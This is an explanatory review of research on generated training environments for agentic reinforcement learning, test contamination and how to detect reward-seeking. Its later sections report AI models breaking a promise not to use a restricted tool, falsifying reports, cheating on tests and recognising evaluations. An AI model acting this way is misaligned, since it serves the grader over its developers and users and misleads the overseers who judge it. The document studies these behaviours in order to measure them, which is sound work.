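Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, present Agent World Model, a pipeline in which GPT-5 writes complete environments. It starts from the names of 100 popular websites and works in five steps:

1. GPT-5 invents similar services, such as a pet-sitting marketplace. Filters keep services that store and change records, remove near-duplicates and cap common categories. This yields 1,000 services.
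2. For each service, GPT-5 writes ten tasks that a user might want done.
3. It designs a database that makes the tasks possible and fills it with sample records.
4. It writes the tools that read and change the database, on average 35 per environment.
5. For each task, it writes a program that compares the database before and after a run. A language model reads the program's findings together with the trajectory and decides whether the agent succeeded.

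If the code for an environment fails to run, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. Generating 100 environments costs about $57. The environments are usable but imperfect. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of them, it found bugs in 74 and classified 14% of the tasks as blocked.

Wang, Xu and colleagues used RL to train three sizes of Qwen3 on 3,315 tasks in 526 of the environments. They tested the agents on BFCLv3, which tests tool calls, on τ²-Bench, and on MCP-Universe, which uses real services such as maps and financial data. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training.

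| Test | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.1 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, by an average of 6.2 points. Xi and colleagues trained each agent in a single environment and found smaller, less consistent gains, but they used different tests.

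Wang, Xu and colleagues also varied the number of environments, which gives more direct evidence that breadth helps. Training the 4B model on only ten environments severely lowered its scores. The scores improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526. However, ten environments contain at most 100 tasks, so repetition as well as lack of variety may have lowered the scores.

The gains were mostly on short tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8B model improved by 26.7 points on the tasks that need the fewest tool calls and by 1.1 points on those that need the most. The gains on MCP-Universe were small in absolute terms. The published percentages imply that it had 179 tasks, so after training the 4B model solved one more task, the 8B model eight more and the 14B model seven more.

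### Tests converted to the training interface

The agents in this study have only two tools, one that lists the environment's tools and one that calls any of them by name. During training, the agent has to request the list exactly once, before doing anything else. If it breaks this rule or writes an invalid call, the run ends with a reward of −1.

Wang, Xu and colleagues converted the test benchmarks to the same two-tool interface because they wanted to measure whether the agent could solve the tasks, not whether it could follow each benchmark's format. In τ²-Bench, for example, an agent normally calls `get_user_details` directly. In the converted version, it asked its calling tool to run `mcp_tool_get_user_details`, and a converter translated the request.

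That is reasonable if the agent will always work behind such a converter. The household shop, for instance, could install one in front of the garden centre's software. But the conversion removes one of the main differences between training and test, because the agent finds and calls tools exactly as it practised, even though the tasks, databases and tool names are new. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* found that an unfamiliar interface removed most of the gain from RL.

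The conversion may also have made the gains look larger, because the base model had no practice with the two-tool rules. Suppose a base model scores 60% with a benchmark's own interface and 50% with the two tools, while the trained agent scores 65% with either. Training then appears to add 15 points on the converted test but only 5 on the original. To measure this effect, a tester would have to run both models with both interfaces.

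But practice with the interface cannot explain the whole gain. Wang, Xu and colleagues also trained agents with a weaker grader, a language model that was given the trajectory but not the database changes. From the smallest model to the largest, these agents' scores on BFCLv3 changed by −3.0, +1.6 and +4.2 points, compared with +9.6, +12.1 and +8.9 for agents trained with the full grader. If learning to list and call tools explained the whole gain, the two groups should have gained about equally.

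Another experiment in the study shows that training in varied environments does not protect an agent from a change that none of them contains. In all 526 training environments, the agents read only the beginning of a run and its last three turns, which kept prompts short. When the 4B agent received the full history instead, its success rate on τ²-Bench fell from 22.6% to 9.4%, below the untrained model's 15.8%. Adding more environments with the same shortened history would probably not have helped.

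### Learning an environment during use

Developers can also train an agent to learn about a new environment while working in it. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a sequence of tasks in the same environment. After each task, the agent writes a hint that is added to its prompt for the next task. RL rewards the agent for success on the current task and on later ones, which encourages it to explore and write useful hints.

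In FrozenLake-Obscure, one of their environments, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. It moves by choosing A, B, C or D, and each new environment assigns these letters to the four directions at random. An agent with holes on three sides therefore has a 75% chance of falling into one on its first move, however capable it is. This limited the gain on the first task, where training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate only from 18% to 45%. On the fourth task, when the hint could explain what the letters meant, the success rate rose from 28% to 76%.

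The agents trained on sequences of four tasks and then improved on sequences of eight, with larger maps. This is a milder test of a long horizon than it may seem, because only the hint passes from one task to the next, so the prompt for the eighth task has the same form as the prompt for the fourth.

Chen, Shi and colleagues tested unseen domains only with the 8B model. After training on FrozenLake-Obscure alone, the model also improved at Alchemy-Random, a game of discovering which elements combine, and at simulated command-line work. But within each command-line sequence, it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little to do with each other. The command-line improvement therefore does not show that the model got better at carrying knowledge from one task to the next. The researchers advise caution about this result.

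They also trained a 27B model in three science and engineering domains, where it roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max running at a low reasoning setting. Its training used different settings and shorter sequences, but the domains were the same, so the comparison does not test it on unseen domains.

### When outsiders cannot see the training data

Testers can establish that material is new to an agent only if they know what the agent trained on. Wang, Xu and colleagues published their environments, but their agents started from Qwen3. They point out that DeepSeek and Qwen have described ways of generating environments without releasing the pipelines or the environments. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI study without knowing the details of its environments and training data, so they used open environments and their own data. They reproduced the core results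 with one open model but got much weaker results with others.

Generated environments can also overlap with a test by accident. EnvScaler, a rival collection of 191 environments, starts from existing sets of tasks. Its 8B agent scored 39.4% on τ²-Bench, higher than the Agent World Model agent, but did worse than the untrained model on the other two benchmarks. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with τ²-Bench. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they did not demonstrate any overlap.

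The most direct remedy is to give outsiders access to training runs. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research, in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), argues that independent assessment of these runs should become standard for leading models. Testers without such access can keep their tasks private, write new ones or generate them with a program.

Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on its exact tasks, but not on similar ones. The test also becomes less secret with use if the agent runs on its developer's servers, because the developer then receives every prompt. Outside researchers cannot check a private test for broken tasks.

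**Newly written tests** rule out copying if the tasks were written after the agent was trained. But a lower score on new tasks may only mean that they are harder, as may be the case for Keren and colleagues' extension of τ²-Bench.

An older model that finished training before either test existed can serve as a control for differences in difficulty. Suppose it scores 50% on a public test and 40% on a newly written counterpart, while a new agent scores 85% and 60%. The older model's score drops by 10 points and the new agent's by 25. The extra 15 points could come from the new agent's exposure to the public test, although a harder new test might also lower the two scores by different amounts.

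**Procedurally generated tests** can produce fresh facts for every run. FrozenLake-Obscure gives some evidence that this prevents agents from relying on memorised answers, since even the trained agent failed most of its first tasks and did much better once it had explored. But its four letters can be assigned to the four directions in only 24 ways, and the agent had learned in training that it needed to work out the assignment. A new instance from the same generator therefore tests whether the agent can apply a practised method to new facts.

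The garden centre could use Agent World Model to generate a private test cheaply, after removing the faulty tasks. But even a new, secret test would be in distribution for an agent trained on environments from the same pipeline. To test the agent out of distribution, the garden centre would need to change something the pipeline keeps fixed, such as the two-tool interface or the assumption that every user has logged in.

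### Why success everywhere can still mislead

An agent that succeeds in every unfamiliar environment may have learned to do what its users and developers want, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two policies get the same score as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

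In a simplified example, 10,000 training updates are split evenly across ten environments, so a skill useful in only one of them gets 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it gets ten. A strategy useful in every environment gets all 10,000 updates in both cases.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is rare at the start, sufficiently diverse training can make it dominant. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be, and a log-log plot of the diversity needed against the initial frequency is roughly a straight line.

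Broader training should also strengthen good habits, such as checking one's work and reading error messages, because these help in most environments. The prediction is about which kinds of strategy gain an advantage, so a broadly trained agent could acquire both good and bad habits.

### Putting the grader and the developer in conflict

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two policies apart by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developer want. They train each copy on about 9,200 artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that present these preferences as facts. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so they give the model no example to imitate.

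For a behaviour f, they calculate

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the developer does not − rate of f when the developer wants f and the grader does not

The shop could use this method to find out why its agent asks customers to confirm a return before processing it. One copy of the agent would learn that the grader rewards confirmation while the shop wants returns processed immediately. The other would learn the reverse.

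| What the agent does | Confirms when only the grader wants it | Confirms when only the shop wants it | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Always follows the shop | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Always confirms, out of habit | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A conventional test, in which the grader rewards confirmation and the shop wants it, would give all three agents a perfect score. Changing the tools, customers or products would not distinguish between them either.

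Changing only the agent's belief about the grader is also not enough. In preliminary experiments, models that learned what one party preferred often inferred that the others wanted the same. An agent that confirms because the grader likes this might then believe that confirming also serves the shop.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

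| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, developer wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developer wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the striking change is the fall to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only the 9% figure could have concluded that the model was honest.

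The shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a similar increase in a second honesty test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports. On average over 14 tests of coding-style choices with no right answer, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

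The method also gave the expected results on models with known goals. The researchers trained models to please the grader, the user or the developer, and on short programming tasks each model showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to please. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a model to cheat on tests, and that model had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

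The o3 checkpoints differ in how much RL they had received, not in how varied it was, so these results do not test the prediction about breadth. Comparing training runs that use the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments would test it directly. The effect also did not appear when *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL.

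Højmark and colleagues found that when a prompt states the grader's preference, models can recognise this as a test, which makes their answers ambiguous. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Implanting the beliefs through training reduces this problem but requires the ability to fine-tune the model, which outside testers may not have.

The test must also keep the agent from choosing a side merely because one preference is more prominent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 training sequences and found that salient features drive how agents generalise. Højmark and colleagues therefore matched the number and length of the documents about each party, but could not rule out every other difference.

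Finally, a model may seek reward in one kind of task but not another. The o3 results come mainly from programming, where unit tests and similar cues often show what the grader checks. The shop would have to repeat the comparison in customer conversations and in unfamiliar software to learn whose preferences its agent follows in each.
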